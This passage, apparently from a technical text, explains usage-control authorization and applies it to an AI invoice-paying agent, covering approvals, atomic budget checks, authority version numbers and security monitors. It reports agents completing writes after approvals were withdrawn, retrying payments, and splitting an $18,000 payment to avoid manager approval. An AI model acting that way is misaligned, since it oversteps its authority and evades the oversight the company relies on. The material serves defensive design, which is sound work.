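stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ the current time is outside the day shift

If she opens the file at 3:50, the system closes it at 4:00. If the system checked only at the start, she could keep the file open all night. An ongoing check alone would let her open it at midnight and use it until the system evaluated the condition. Park and Sandhu therefore use both checks in this example, and they expect most ongoing authorizations to need an earlier check as well.

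An ongoing requirement must hold throughout the access, but Park and Sandhu let implementers decide how often the system checks it. If the system checks once a minute, a violation can last almost a minute.

#### An ongoing obligation

A free internet service might require its users to keep an advertisement open. Each ongoing obligation specifies who must act, on what, how and when. Here that is (s, advertisement window, keep active, always), and the rule is:

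stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onFulfilled(s, advertisement window, keep active, always)

The symbol ¬ means "not". If the user closes the window, the system disconnects her. The last element could instead require her to click an advertisement every 30 minutes or every 20 pages.

#### Ten users at once

An ongoing authorization can also end one person's access because of what another person does. In Park and Sandhu's example, at most 10 people may use an object at the same time. When an 11th person requests access, the system grants it and raises the count to 11. The ongoing check then fails, so the system ends the access of whoever started earliest and lowers the count to 10.

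The records the system must keep depend on the rule for choosing which user to stop. To stop the user who has been idle longest, the system must update its record of each user's last activity during use. To stop the user with the most total usage in completed sessions, it adds each session's length to the user's total when the session ends. A user still in her first session therefore has a total of zero, however long that session has lasted.

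### RBAC as a special case

Park and Sandhu express RBAC with role hierarchies as a preA0 model. The subject's attribute is the set of roles active in the session, actRole(s). For each object and right, Prole(o, r) is the set of roles that have the permission. The rule is:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ there are a role in actRole(s) and a role′ in Prole(o, r) such that role ≥ role′

Here ≥ means "is the same as or senior to". Suppose the clerk activates Bookkeeper, and the permission to read the ledger belongs to the role Ledger Reader. Bookkeeper is senior to Ledger Reader, so she passes the test. The system decides before use and changes no attributes, so in this form RBAC needs only one of the 16 models.

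Park and Sandhu add an update before use to create a version of RBAC that activates roles automatically. If none of a user's active roles permits a request but another of her assigned roles does, the system activates that role. They acknowledge that this version loses RBAC's support for least privilege, which depends on users activating roles themselves.

Mutable attributes can also supply the rule that RBAC's dynamic separation of duty lacks, that whoever prepared a payment can't approve it. Zhang and colleagues record on each check who prepared it. A supervisor may issue the check only if

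preparer ≠ null ∧ issuer = null ∧ preparer ≠ the supervisor's own identity

where null means that the field is still empty. The system then records her as the issuer. Changing roles doesn't help her because the preparer's name stays with the check.

A usage limit also works differently in access control lists and capability lists. If an object's access control list names groups of people, a limit naturally applies to a whole group, such as 50 printings of a report by the sales department. If a person's capability list names groups of objects, the limit applies to her use of all the objects in a group, such as 50 printings of anything in the archive. Park and Sandhu observe that earlier work had rarely discussed this difference.

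### From request to end

The 2004 definitions don't specify every step of an access. Zhang and colleagues give each access one of six statuses and name the actions that change its status.

| Status before | Action | Who performs it | Status after |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial | tryaccess | subject | requesting |
| requesting | permitaccess | system | accessing |
| requesting | denyaccess | system | denied |
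| accessing | endaccess | subject | end |
| accessing | revokeaccess | system | revoked |

The system can update attributes before permitting access, after denying it, repeatedly during the access, and after the access ends. The last update can depend on how the access ended. For example, the system might add the time used to the subject's total if she finished normally, or record the reason for auditors if it revoked her access.

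Zhang and colleagues write the rules in an extended form of the temporal logic of actions, which Leslie Lamport developed for describing systems whose state changes over time. A state gives a value to every attribute, and a formula makes a claim about a sequence of states. The operator □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". For a pre-authorization with tests p₁ to pᵢ, the rule is:

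permitaccess(s, o, r) → ◆(tryaccess(s, o, r) ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pᵢ)

The system may permit the access only if all the tests were true when the subject made the request.

The notation requires a designer to specify when a test must hold, which matters if attributes can change between the request and the permission. Suppose Alice has exactly $10 when she asks for a $10 book, and another charge reduces her credit to $4 before the system responds. The rule above would still allow the access. Zhang and colleagues also write out two stricter versions that would refuse it, one requiring the tests to hold when the system gives permission and the other requiring them to hold throughout the wait. They choose the loosest version because the system's own charge for the book reduces Alice's credit from $10 to $0 before permission, so a test at the moment of permission would fail even though she had paid.

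An ongoing authorization has this rule:

□(¬(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pᵢ) ∧ state(s, o, r) = accessing → revokeaccess(s, o, r))

If a test is false at any point during an access, the system revokes the access. In one example, Bob is an employee with a temporary certificate for a short project. While he reads sensitive information, the system keeps checking whether his certificate is on the organisation's list of revoked certificates. If it is, he loses access immediately.

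This settles what happens to the reader of a withdrawn file in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, but stopping access may be the wrong outcome. Zhang and colleagues also write the rule for junior doctors as an ongoing obligation, so the system revokes permission if the senior doctor stops monitoring the operation, even though the junior doctor should not abandon a patient mid-operation. The core models can respond to a failed ongoing check only by stopping access, so a designer has to limit such checks to uses that can stop safely.

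Eight rule patterns, two for decisions and six for updates, are enough to write any policy in the model. Zhang and colleagues call this completeness and describe its proof as trivially true by definition. They also prove soundness, meaning that for any set of rules made from different patterns, at least one system can satisfy them all. This guarantee is modest, since a consistent set of rules can still allow something its author didn't intend.

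The logic describes one access at a time and doesn't capture how simultaneous accesses interact. It also assumes that every update happens instantly. In a real shop, the network might fail after Alice has received the book but before the system has reduced her credit. The designer would need separate logging and recovery mechanisms for such failures.

### Can a subject ever obtain a right?

An auditor can use an access matrix to look up what someone may do now, but she may also want to know what that person could do after a series of permitted steps. The safety question is whether a subject can ever obtain a particular right over a particular object, given a starting state and a set of rules.

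Mutable attributes make this question more pressing, because any access may allow another. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, a doctor may perform an operation only if he has already performed at least three, and each operation adds one to his count. Under this rule alone, a new doctor could never operate. Zhang and colleagues note that another rule might let him operate with a senior doctor present. If those operations count, he can operate alone after three, which is presumably what the hospital wants. In a larger system, a similar chain could give someone a right that nobody intended.

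In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that the safety question is undecidable for the access matrix in general, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every set of rules and every starting state. Koch, Mancini and Parisi-Presicce report in *Decidability of Safety in Graph-Based Models for Access Control* that the same work found the question decidable if each command makes only a single basic change to the matrix.

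Zhang, Sandhu and Parisi-Presicce proved in *Safety Analysis of Usage Control Authorization Models* (2006) that the safety question is also undecidable in general for UCON's pre-authorizations. UCON rules can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A procedure that always answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any program eventually halts, and no procedure can do that.

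Undecidability doesn't make a particular policy unsafe, or even hard to analyse. It does give designers a reason to choose restricted models for which a procedure exists. The 2006 paper identified two, and Rajkumar and Sandhu, in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains*, later removed one of the restrictions. These are the main cases for pre-authorizations:

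| Values an attribute can take | New objects | Is safety decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| no restriction | no restriction | no |
| finitely many | none | yes |
| finitely many | a limited number | yes |
| finitely many | any number | yes |
| infinitely many, for even one attribute | none | not in general |
| infinitely many, but updates can't do arithmetic | none | yes |

Rajkumar and Sandhu illustrate the fourth case with a game. Every object has a number from 0 to 3 and one of three colours. A blue player can mark a white ball, which turns it red and adds one to the player's number. When the number reaches 3, the player can hit a ball. A player can also add new players without limit.

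If the game begins with one player at 0 and four white balls, the player can mark three balls and then hit one, so someone can obtain the right to hit. The number of players may grow without limit, but each object has one of 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of number and colour, and a subject and an object together have at most 12 × 12 = 144 combinations. Since the rules depend only on these values, a procedure doesn't need to follow every player to work out which combinations the game can reach.

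A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve. Rajkumar and Sandhu show that this one is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems.

The fifth case matters for money because a balance with no upper limit has infinitely many possible values. Rajkumar and Sandhu's *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains* cites a proof that one such attribute is enough to make safety undecidable, even if nobody can create objects. If Alice's credit can't exceed $100 and the shop counts it in whole cents, it has 10,001 possible values, and the finite result applies. Two such balances have about 100 million combinations, so a designer who wants a usable answer might have to track a few broad ranges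 instead of exact amounts.

The 2006 model behind these results also simplifies how people use a system. It treats each access as a single step and runs the steps one after another. It leaves out outside events, such as Alice adding credit with a bank card. It also leaves ongoing authorizations for later work, because their outcome depends on which accesses happen at the same time and how each one ends. Other researchers have since studied ongoing authorizations in systems with finitely many attribute values and no creation of new objects.

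### What the core model leaves out

Park and Sandhu deliberately kept the core model small. They mention the right to delegate but don't model it, so Alice can't use the model's rules to lend a friend her right to read a book. They list delegation as one of the crucial issues for later work.

The model also leaves out administration. It takes the rules, role assignments and prices as given, so it assumes that administrators have already enforced static separation of duty. The core model also excludes monthly bills. A music library can record each hour Alice listens, but her obligation to pay at the end of the month, which Park and Sandhu call a global obligation, affects only later requests.

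The core also covers only the person who wants to use an object. The object's provider may also have obligations, as may anyone who uses information about another person. For example, when Alice plays a song, the system may log what she listened to. Park and Sandhu suggest controlling the log as a new object, with Alice as the provider and the distributor having to respect her terms. They leave the details to further research.

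Finally, Park and Sandhu don't design the monitor needed to enforce the rules on the recipient's computer once the data has left the provider. They also leave open how a system obtains trustworthy attributes. This is harder when attributes are mutable, because the system has to protect every change as well as the original value. If a music player stores the number of remaining plays in an ordinary file, Alice can copy the file before she listens and put the copy back when the plays run out.

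## Usage control applied to a running agent

Ongoing checks suit uses that last a while, such as playing an hour of music. An agent's call to release a payment may finish in milliseconds, too quickly to interrupt. If each tool call counts as a separate use, usage control consists only of a check before the call and an update to some attributes.

The ongoing checks become useful when the whole task counts as one use. For the invoice agent, that use begins when the clerk hands over the October invoices and lasts up to 30 days. Each tool call is a shorter use within it. The system checks each call before it runs and keeps checking the task until it ends. Both checks rely on the same attributes, such as the amount left in the budget.

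The software around the agent has to track the task because the tool interface doesn't. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes calls under the Model Context Protocol as stateless and authorized by tool name, regardless of the circumstances. A user who lets an agent review one public issue on GitHub, a site for sharing code, may give it access to every repository the tool can reach. Without a record linking the calls, a system also can't determine how many payments the agent has already made.

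The effects of a call can outlast the call. If the agent sets up a standing order, the call ends at once but the bank pays the supplier every month. To stop the use, the system therefore has to block further calls, close the sub-agents' sessions, remove queued payments and cancel the standing order. It should normally stop the agent between calls, since interrupting a payment halfway could leave the company unsure whether the money was sent.

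### Authorizations, obligations and conditions

All three of UCON's kinds of check are useful for the invoice task.

| Check | Before a payment | During the task |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | the account number matches the supplier directory, and the budget covers the amount | the clerk's grant is still in force |
| Obligation | a manager approves any payment over $10,000 | the clerk reviews the list of payments every day |
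| Condition | the bank is accepting payments | the company has not declared a security emergency |

The daily review is an obligation on the clerk, not the agent. If she falls ill and misses it, the agent doesn't carry on unsupervised for three weeks. UCON's core models would end the task, but pausing it seems better because she or a colleague could then resume it.

Some duties come due only after the use. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) gives the example of a marketing company that may download electricity data but must delete it within ten days. The invoice agent might similarly have to file a receipt for every October payment by 5 November. Like the music library's monthly bill, this duty can affect only later requests, so the company could enforce it by withholding the grant for November's invoices. Akaichi and Kirrane also include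 dispensations, which waive an existing obligation. The company could use one to exempt its monthly rent from the manager's approval.

### Approval as an obligation

The attribute rule for releasing payments treated the manager's approval as a value to look up. In UCON, the company can write it as an obligation on her:

allowed(agent, payment, release) ⇒ amount ≤ 10,000 ∨ preFulfilled(manager, payment, approve)

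When the agent tries to release $14,000, the system can pause the call, ask the manager, and continue if she approves. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) allows for this by defining four possible decisions: permit, deny, hold until a requirement is met, and escalate to someone with authority to decide. The action does not proceed while it is held or escalated.

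Even if a manager reads a request carefully before approving it, the approval fails if the software applies it to something else. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories about faults that vendors had fixed in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product carried out an action that the approval had never covered. For example, a user approved a command shown on the screen, and the product ran it with hidden arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one case, a user approved running a script, and the product still treated the approval as valid after someone had rewritten the script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw alone, so the collection doesn't show how common such faults are.

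To avoid both problems, the payment system should record the supplier, account number, amount and order that the manager approved, and compare them with the payment. It should also mark the approval as used so that the agent can't make two payments of $14,000 on one approval.

An approval can take days, so the loosest rule of Zhang and colleagues, which tests everything at the time of the request, is too weak here. The tests of the order, the account number and the approval should pass at the moment of release. The budget can be tested at the time of the request, because the system can set the money aside then.

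### A budget that each payment reduces

The $10,000 rule applies to one payment at a time, so the agent could make 40 payments of $9,000 without needing an approval, for a total of $360,000. To enforce the monthly cap, the payment system needs a mutable attribute, the balance, which starts at $50,000:

allowed(agent, payment, release) ⇒ balance ≥ amount

preUpdate: balance = balance − amount

The system then allows five of the payments:

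| Payment of $9,000 | Balance before | Decision | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $50,000 | allow | $41,000 |
| 2nd | $41,000 | allow | $32,000 |
| 3rd | $32,000 | allow | $23,000 |
| 4th | $23,000 | allow | $14,000 |
| 5th | $14,000 | allow | $5,000 |
| 6th | $5,000 | refuse | $5,000 |

The agent could still pay a smaller invoice of up to $5,000.

#### Two payments at the same time

Now suppose that two sub-agents each try to pay $4,000 from the remaining $5,000. The payment system handles the requests at the same time:

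1. For the first request, it reads a balance of $5,000 and finds it sufficient.
2. For the second request, it also reads $5,000 and finds it sufficient.
3. It makes the first payment and records a balance of $1,000.
4. It makes the second payment and again records a balance of $1,000.

Each payment passed the test, but the company has now paid $45,000 + $8,000 = $53,000. The record still wrongly shows $1,000, so the system would allow another payment of that size.

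To prevent this, the payment system must check and update the balance in one atomic step, so that no other request can run between the check and the update. The instruction becomes "subtract $4,000 if at least $4,000 remains, and otherwise refuse". The first payment then leaves $1,000, and the system refuses the second.

Agent budgets don't always have this protection. Bounded Agents, a system in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, uses a session's history and budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions, but its guarantee depends on the system deciding on one action at a time. MasuGate, which Shajari describes, handles simultaneous decisions by requiring that the state immediately before each action justify that action. The second payment of $4,000 fails this requirement because only $1,000 remained when it went out.

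The company could also divide the budget in advance. If it gives eight sub-agents $6,250 each and deducts those shares from the main balance, their total spending can't exceed $50,000 and they never compete for the same money. But no sub-agent could then pay a $9,000 invoice, even with most of the budget unspent.

An overly strict check on a shared balance can cause needless refusals. Santos-Grueiro had 16 processes try to change one record at the same moment, each with an authorization tied to the record's current version. In every burst, one change succeeded and the service refused the other 15 because the version had changed. That rule makes sense for a document, which the first change may have altered in some important way, but it would be a poor one for a budget. If $20,000 remains, the company can afford sixteen payments of $1,000 in any order, so the system should test only whether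 enough money is left.

#### Payments with an unknown outcome

If a payment fails, the system should return the money to the balance, which UCON can express as an update after use. A payment whose confirmation never arrives is harder to handle, because the agent can overspend if the system returns the money and the payment did go through.

An agent may also retry a call when the outcome is uncertain. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) reports that agents frequently did this across 10,152 runs, repeating the call in an equivalent form. Single-use tokens didn't prevent the repeats because each one could come with a new token. The paper's system, CapLease, keeps a record of the authorization behind the tokens and uses up that authorization in atomic steps, whichever token the agent presents.

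The invoice system could similarly reserve $4,000 under the invoice number when the agent asks to pay, and hold it until the bank confirms that the payment succeeded or failed. A second attempt to pay the invoice would then fail, even with a new token. The balance may be $4,000 too low until the bank replies, but that seems a less serious mistake than paying twice.

### Approvals that lapse before the action

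OWASP, a software security non-profit, uses the term "workflow authorization drift" for a common problem with long tasks. In its example, which Shajari recounts, a procurement agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase still goes through on the old token. OWASP recommends reauthorizing each action and limiting permissions by task and time.

Even if the system checks the manager's approval just before sending the payment, she could withdraw it in between. Santos-Grueiro, who cites UCON as earlier work on re-evaluating rights during use, proposes commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change also checks the authority for it, in the same atomic step. The authority is complete only if the grant is still in force, the facts are up to date, the prerequisites are finished, the authority matches the exact action, and nobody has cancelled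 that branch of the work.

A single approval also has to meet all the conditions. Suppose one manager approves a payment against version 7 of an order. The supplier then revises the order to version 8, and a second manager approves the new version but later withdraws his approval. If the system checks separately whether some approval is in force and whether some approval matches the current order, both checks pass. The first manager's approval is still in force and the second manager's matches version 8, but nobody currently approves a payment against version 8.

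#### Do agents notice the change?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop on their own. Five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the researcher's software withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task without valid authority.

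| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the runs. The first column makes the models look worse than they were, since the agents could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes with their tools. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

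A notice worked much better than a tool for checking the status, mainly because most models often didn't use the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. But a notice can come too late. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen issued the final write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

Better judgement doesn't help a model that has no chance to reconsider a write after the facts change. LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows the model the current state when it requests a write, waits for a person's approval, then carries out the write without checking again. In 23 runs where the facts changed during that wait, LangChain carried out all 28 writes that lacked valid authority. In matching runs with Santos-Grueiro's check, the system refused all 28.

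A check can also be too sensitive. In some runs, the policy tied each approval to an entire record, and the service refused writes because someone had changed a field the agent had never read. A payment approval should depend on the account number and the amount due, but probably not on the delivery address.

An agent can continue its task after one action is refused. In another experiment, coding agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result after the software had withdrawn their approval without telling them. With the three strongest models, the release service blocked all 12 attempts, and in 11 runs the agent instead published to a test environment, which its instructions had named as an alternative and which it had separate permission to use. The clerk could likewise tell the invoice agent to set a refused invoice aside for her and go on to the next one.

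### Authority that depends on current evidence

Shajari's framework, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), extends usage control to cases where circumstances change but nobody withdraws an approval. A system using UCON decides whether a use may continue, and one using ACCA also decides how much the agent should be allowed to do under present conditions.

The person or organisation responsible for the agent first sets a ceiling, the most that the agent may ever do. Evidence such as test results then supports claims about how reliable the agent is. Evidence counts only if it is valid, for example authentic and not expired, and also applicable to the current situation. A policy determines how much authority those claims justify:

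effective authority = F(ceiling, current state, applicable evidence, supported claims, policy)

The effective authority can never exceed the ceiling. It has a version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch. The number increases by one whenever the effective authority grows or shrinks, and otherwise stays the same. Each action carries the version number that was current when the system approved it. Just before the action takes effect, the enforcement point compares that number with the current one and rejects the action if they differ.

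Suppose the company tested the invoice agent on domestic invoices and lets it make payments of up to $10,000 by itself. Then invoices from a new foreign subsidiary start to arrive. The test results are still valid for domestic invoices but don't apply to foreign ones, so the policy lowers the agent's limit to $1,000 and the version changes from 1 to 2. The enforcement point then rejects an $8,200 payment that was approved under version 1 and is still in the queue, even though nobody withdrew the approval. Replacing the agent's model could have the same effect.

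The enforcement point would also reject a queued $300 payment, even though it is well within the new limit, because one version number covers all of the agent's authority. The agent would have to request it again. Shajari suggests separate version numbers for different tasks or kinds of action, but the prototype doesn't have them.

Some changes affect a single action without altering the agent's general authority. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance check clears a particular order for $8,000. If someone withdraws the clearance, the agent's limit remains $10,000 and the version number doesn't change. ACCA therefore allows for a second number that tracks the approvals and other facts behind individual actions. The prototype also lacks this second number, although handling the cancelled order in the invoice example would require it.

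#### The trading tests

Shajari built the prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and tested it with a simulated broker. In the main test, the ceiling was $30,000 per order, but the evidence justified only $10,000. When the market moved into conditions the earlier evaluation hadn't covered, the agent's limit fell to $1,000, and it could only propose orders in a practice environment. When the market returned to normal, the agent got its earlier authority back. The version number went from 1 to 2 to 3.

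In a second test, the prototype received an order approved under version 1 when the current version was 2. It rejected the order without contacting the broker. In a control test, changing a dashboard's colour theme did not alter the agent's authority or the version number, and an order approved before the change still went through.

Another test applied two policies to the same evidence. After assurance fell, the cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The agent's authority therefore depends on how much risk someone decides to accept, as well as on the evidence.

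These tests are useful, but they show only that the prototype follows its own rules. Shajari, who has two pending patent applications in this area, designed the framework, the prototype and the tests. The test software supplied each change directly, so the results don't show how quickly a real system would detect a market disruption. The simulated broker also had none of the delays or uncertain outcomes of a real one. The tests didn't compare the prototype with a well-built alternative, such as short-lived permissions with a check before each order.

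### Actions that nobody can undo

A payment passes through several stages. The company records its intention to pay, releases the payment to the bank's interface, and later enters it in the ledger, while the bank accepts the payment at some point in between. Shajari distinguishes kinds of enforcement by how close the last check comes to the final effect. For a payment, they work roughly as follows:

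| Last check of authority | What the check prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent makes the request | payments without authority at that moment | the authority lapses while the payment is in the queue |
| Just before the call to the bank | most payments whose authority lapsed in the queue | the authority lapses during the call |
| In the same step as the company's own payment record | a record made after the authority lapsed | the authority lapses before the bank accepts the payment |
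| In the same step as the bank's acceptance | acceptance after the authority lapsed | the company changes its mind after the bank accepts |

The last arrangement works only if the bank agrees to check the company's current version number before accepting the payment. Otherwise, the company can shorten the gap but can't eliminate it.

Once the bank has irrevocably accepted a payment, revoking permission can only stop later payments. The company can ask for the money back, but a thief is unlikely to return it. Ongoing checks are therefore most valuable before the payment. The company could hold every payment to a new account for 24 hours, so that the clerk has time to notice a forged invoice and cancel. The monthly cap limits the loss to $50,000 if every other check fails.

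The final check may also involve two services, one that handles approvals and one that makes the payment. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact action, which works once and soon expires. The reservation remains usable until then, even if the manager withdraws her approval. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes more legitimate actions fail. In tests with 16 processes working on separate records, about 96% of actions finished in time when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, and nearly all did when they lasted 300. A manager's withdrawal could therefore take effect in well under a second, at least when both services are in the same data centre zone, as they were in these tests.

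### Specifying and running the checks

Usage control is harder to specify than attribute-based access control. In *Specifying a Usage Control System*, Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider the XACML standard sufficient to specify how attribute policies behave, but they found specification less simple once attributes can change during use. They identify difficulties with continuous control, obligations and concurrency in a practical system. They specify UCON+, an extended version of usage control, and implement the specification with Answer Set Programming, in which a designer writes logical rules and a solver finds the outcomes consistent with them.

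The invoice agent raises questions of all three kinds. If the clerk's grant expires while a payment is on its way to the bank, the specification must define whether that payment counts as part of the task. If a manager approves a payment and then leaves the company, it must define whether her obligation is still fulfilled. And if the clerk raises the budget at the same moment as two sub-agents spend from it, the result shouldn't depend on which program writes last. If the specification leaves these questions open, engineers will still settle them in the code, perhaps inconsistently.

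A system can also check only what it can observe. If a thief takes over a supplier's email account and nobody notices, a rule that suspends payments to compromised suppliers does nothing. ACCA has the same limitation, because the version number changes only after the system detects the new circumstances and recalculates the agent's authority. False alarms are a problem too. Shajari warns that an attacker could keep triggering adverse evidence to reduce an agent's authority and invalidate its pending actions. For example, a stranger might be able to halt the company's payments just by sending suspicious invoices.

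The checks seem to be fast. In Shajari's benchmark, comparing two version numbers took 0.08 microseconds, and recalculating the agent's authority after an important change took 3.6 microseconds. Those figures exclude networks, databases and evidence gathering, and they come from a security-operations setup, not the trading system. Santos-Grueiro's measurements are closer to real use. Issuing a reservation and using it to make a change took 47 to 57 milliseconds, including communication between two services. Less than 1 millisecond of that came from using his system instead of a simpler authorizer.

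Checking the invoice task once a minute for 30 days would require 43,200 checks. At 50 milliseconds each, they would take 36 minutes of processing over the month. Outages could cause longer delays, because the payment system has to stop paying whenever it can't reach the service that confirms the clerk's grant. A manager could also easily take longer than 36 minutes to answer one approval request.

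## Sequences of individually permitted actions

An agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a payment in two. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $18,000. The agent tries to pay it, and the payment system refuses because the manager hasn't approved it. The agent then pays $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon. Both payments are below the $10,000 threshold for manager approval, go to the account on file, and fit within the month's budget, so the system allows them without the manager's approval.

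The earlier attribute rule would have blocked both payments if it required each to equal the order amount. But many companies pay for large orders in instalments, so suppose this company's rule allows any payment up to the amount still owed.

An agent may get around a limit without trying to. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may replan after a timeout, changing the call's details, splitting the request or switching tools. A refusal could have the same effect, especially if the error message gives the limit.

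The easiest remedy is to apply the threshold to the whole invoice, so that the first $9,000 payment needs approval. This fails if the supplier bills one delivery as two $9,000 invoices. To catch that, the system has to check earlier payments too. RBAC doesn't include rules about sequences, and the monthly budget doesn't help because $18,000 is well within it.

### Permissions that a task creates and uses up

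One way to control a sequence is to create each permission only when the work reaches the point that needs it. *Task-Based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) develops this idea. It extends the subject, object and action of the access matrix with the authorization step that creates the permission and a limit on how often and for how long the subject may use it.

Gupta and Sandhu (2021), in *Towards Activity-Centric Access Control for Smart Collaborative Ecosystems*, compare an authorization step to a signature on a paper form. The step activates certain permissions for a limited period. The system counts each use and deactivates the permission when the count reaches its limit. For the $18,000 invoice, the steps might be:

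1. The ledger confirms the order, which lets the agent prepare one payment.
2. The manager approves it, which lets the agent release that payment once within ten days.
3. The agent releases the payment, which uses up the permission.

The agent can't release any money for this invoice until the manager approves, so it can't avoid the approval by splitting the payment. Approval allows one payment, and a second would need another authorization step. Usage control can also count uses with a mutable attribute, but TBAC additionally ties the permission to a point in the workflow.

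Gupta and Sandhu object that TBAC doesn't consider how activities running at the same time affect each other. On a smart farm, for example, the sprinklers must stay off while a drone sprays weeds. They propose an activity-centric model in which relations between activities help determine whether an activity may start. In the invoice case, the company could block payments to a supplier while another agent is changing that supplier's bank details. The proposal is an outline for future models rather than a tested system.

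### Past access that limits future access

Brewer and Nash (1989) modelled a rule from the financial world in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. An analyst with inside information about one company shouldn't advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash group files by company, and companies into conflict-of-interest classes such as banks or oil companies. If H is the set of companies whose files the analyst has already read, she may read a file about company c only if

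c ∈ H, or no company in H is in the same class as c

At first H is empty and she may read anything. If she opens a file about Oil Company A, she can still read about a bank but can no longer read about Oil Company B, even though no administrator has changed her permissions.

Brewer and Nash also restrict writing, because the analyst could otherwise copy Oil Company A's figures into the bank's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could read them. She may therefore write to one company's files only if she can't read confidential files about any other. Once she has read confidential files about two companies, she can't write to either one's files. Sandhu later argued that this rule was too strict for practical use, and that the model should distinguish the analyst from the separate sessions in which she works.

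That distinction suits agents well. Suppose an accounting firm runs invoice agents for two competing shops. A human accountant can't forget one shop's prices before opening the other's ledger, but the firm can start an agent in a new session with an empty memory. The wall can then apply to the session instead of the model. It must also cover every file, memory store and message channel that sessions share, or one agent could leave the prices where the other can read them.

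Surapani and colleagues propose a related rule for prompt injection. After an agent reads untrusted content, it loses its automatic permission to write in that session, and each later write needs fresh authorization. If an agent reads an invoice before every payment, someone would have to authorize every payment.

A Chinese Wall policy records which companies' files a subject has read, but not payment amounts. It could stop the agent from working for two competitors, but not from paying the same supplier twice.

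### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program has taken so far and can stop the program before the next one. He modeled the monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states, a starting state, and transitions that give the next state for each permitted step. If the current state has no transition for a step, the monitor stops the program.

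One of his examples prevents a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, where the program may send any number of messages. Reading a file moves the automaton to a "file read" state, which has no transition for sending.

An automaton for the split invoice needs to keep two facts about each order. Let t be the total released so far, and let a be "yes" if the manager has approved the full $18,000 and "no" otherwise. The automaton starts at (0, no) and has these transitions:

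- when the manager approves, (t, no) becomes (t, yes)
- when the agent releases x without approval, (t, no) becomes (t + x, no), provided that t + x ≤ 10,000
- when the agent releases x with approval, (t, yes) becomes (t + x, yes), provided that t + x ≤ 18,000

| Step | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent releases $9,000 | (0, no) | allow | (9,000, no) |
| Agent releases $9,000 | (9,000, no) | refuse | (9,000, no) |
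| Manager approves | (9,000, no) | record | (9,000, yes) |
| Agent releases $9,000 | (9,000, yes) | allow | (18,000, yes) |

The total belongs to the order, so billing the delivery as two invoices doesn't reset it. In usage control, t and a would be mutable attributes of the order. Schneider's monitor would end the program when it refused a call, but an agent's monitor can block the call and let the agent continue to the next invoice.

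The automaton allows the first payment of $9,000 because the company permits payments of up to $10,000 without approval, and the agent might stop there. If the company wants to prevent even that first payment, it has to apply the threshold to the size of the order.

Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only policies that can be checked on each run of the program separately from other possible runs. Each violation must also happen at a definite point, and no later step can be able to correct it. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, but this meaning of "safety" is unrelated to the question of whether a subject can ever obtain a right.

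Some sensible policies for the invoice agent lack these features. For example, "The agent must eventually tell the clerk about every refused invoice" has no definite point of violation, because the agent might still tell her later. Adding a two-day deadline would create one, but a monitor that can only stop steps still couldn't make the agent send the message. The company would do better to have ordinary software send it.

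A monitor can't enforce the rule "the agent must not split a payment to avoid approval" from a single run, because the agent's purpose depends on what it would have done without the approval threshold. The monitor therefore has to limit the total, which also blocks instalments that weren't meant to avoid approval.

The company must decide which payments to add together. If it adds up everything it pays a supplier in a month, the agent can't avoid the threshold by spreading payments over several orders. But four ordinary invoices for $3,000 each from one supplier in a month would total $12,000, and the fourth would need the manager's approval.

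### Workflows that an agent makes up

Workflow controls such as TBAC work best when somebody can list the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Suppose a supplier delivers a third of an order late, sends a credit note, and asks for payment in euros. A good clerk would sort this out, and the agent might too, but the workflow has no authorization step for this case.

If a company permits only the steps listed in a workflow, the agent has to stop whenever something unusual happens, and the company loses much of the benefit of using an agent. If the company adds a general permission for unforeseen cases, the agent can use it to bypass the workflow.

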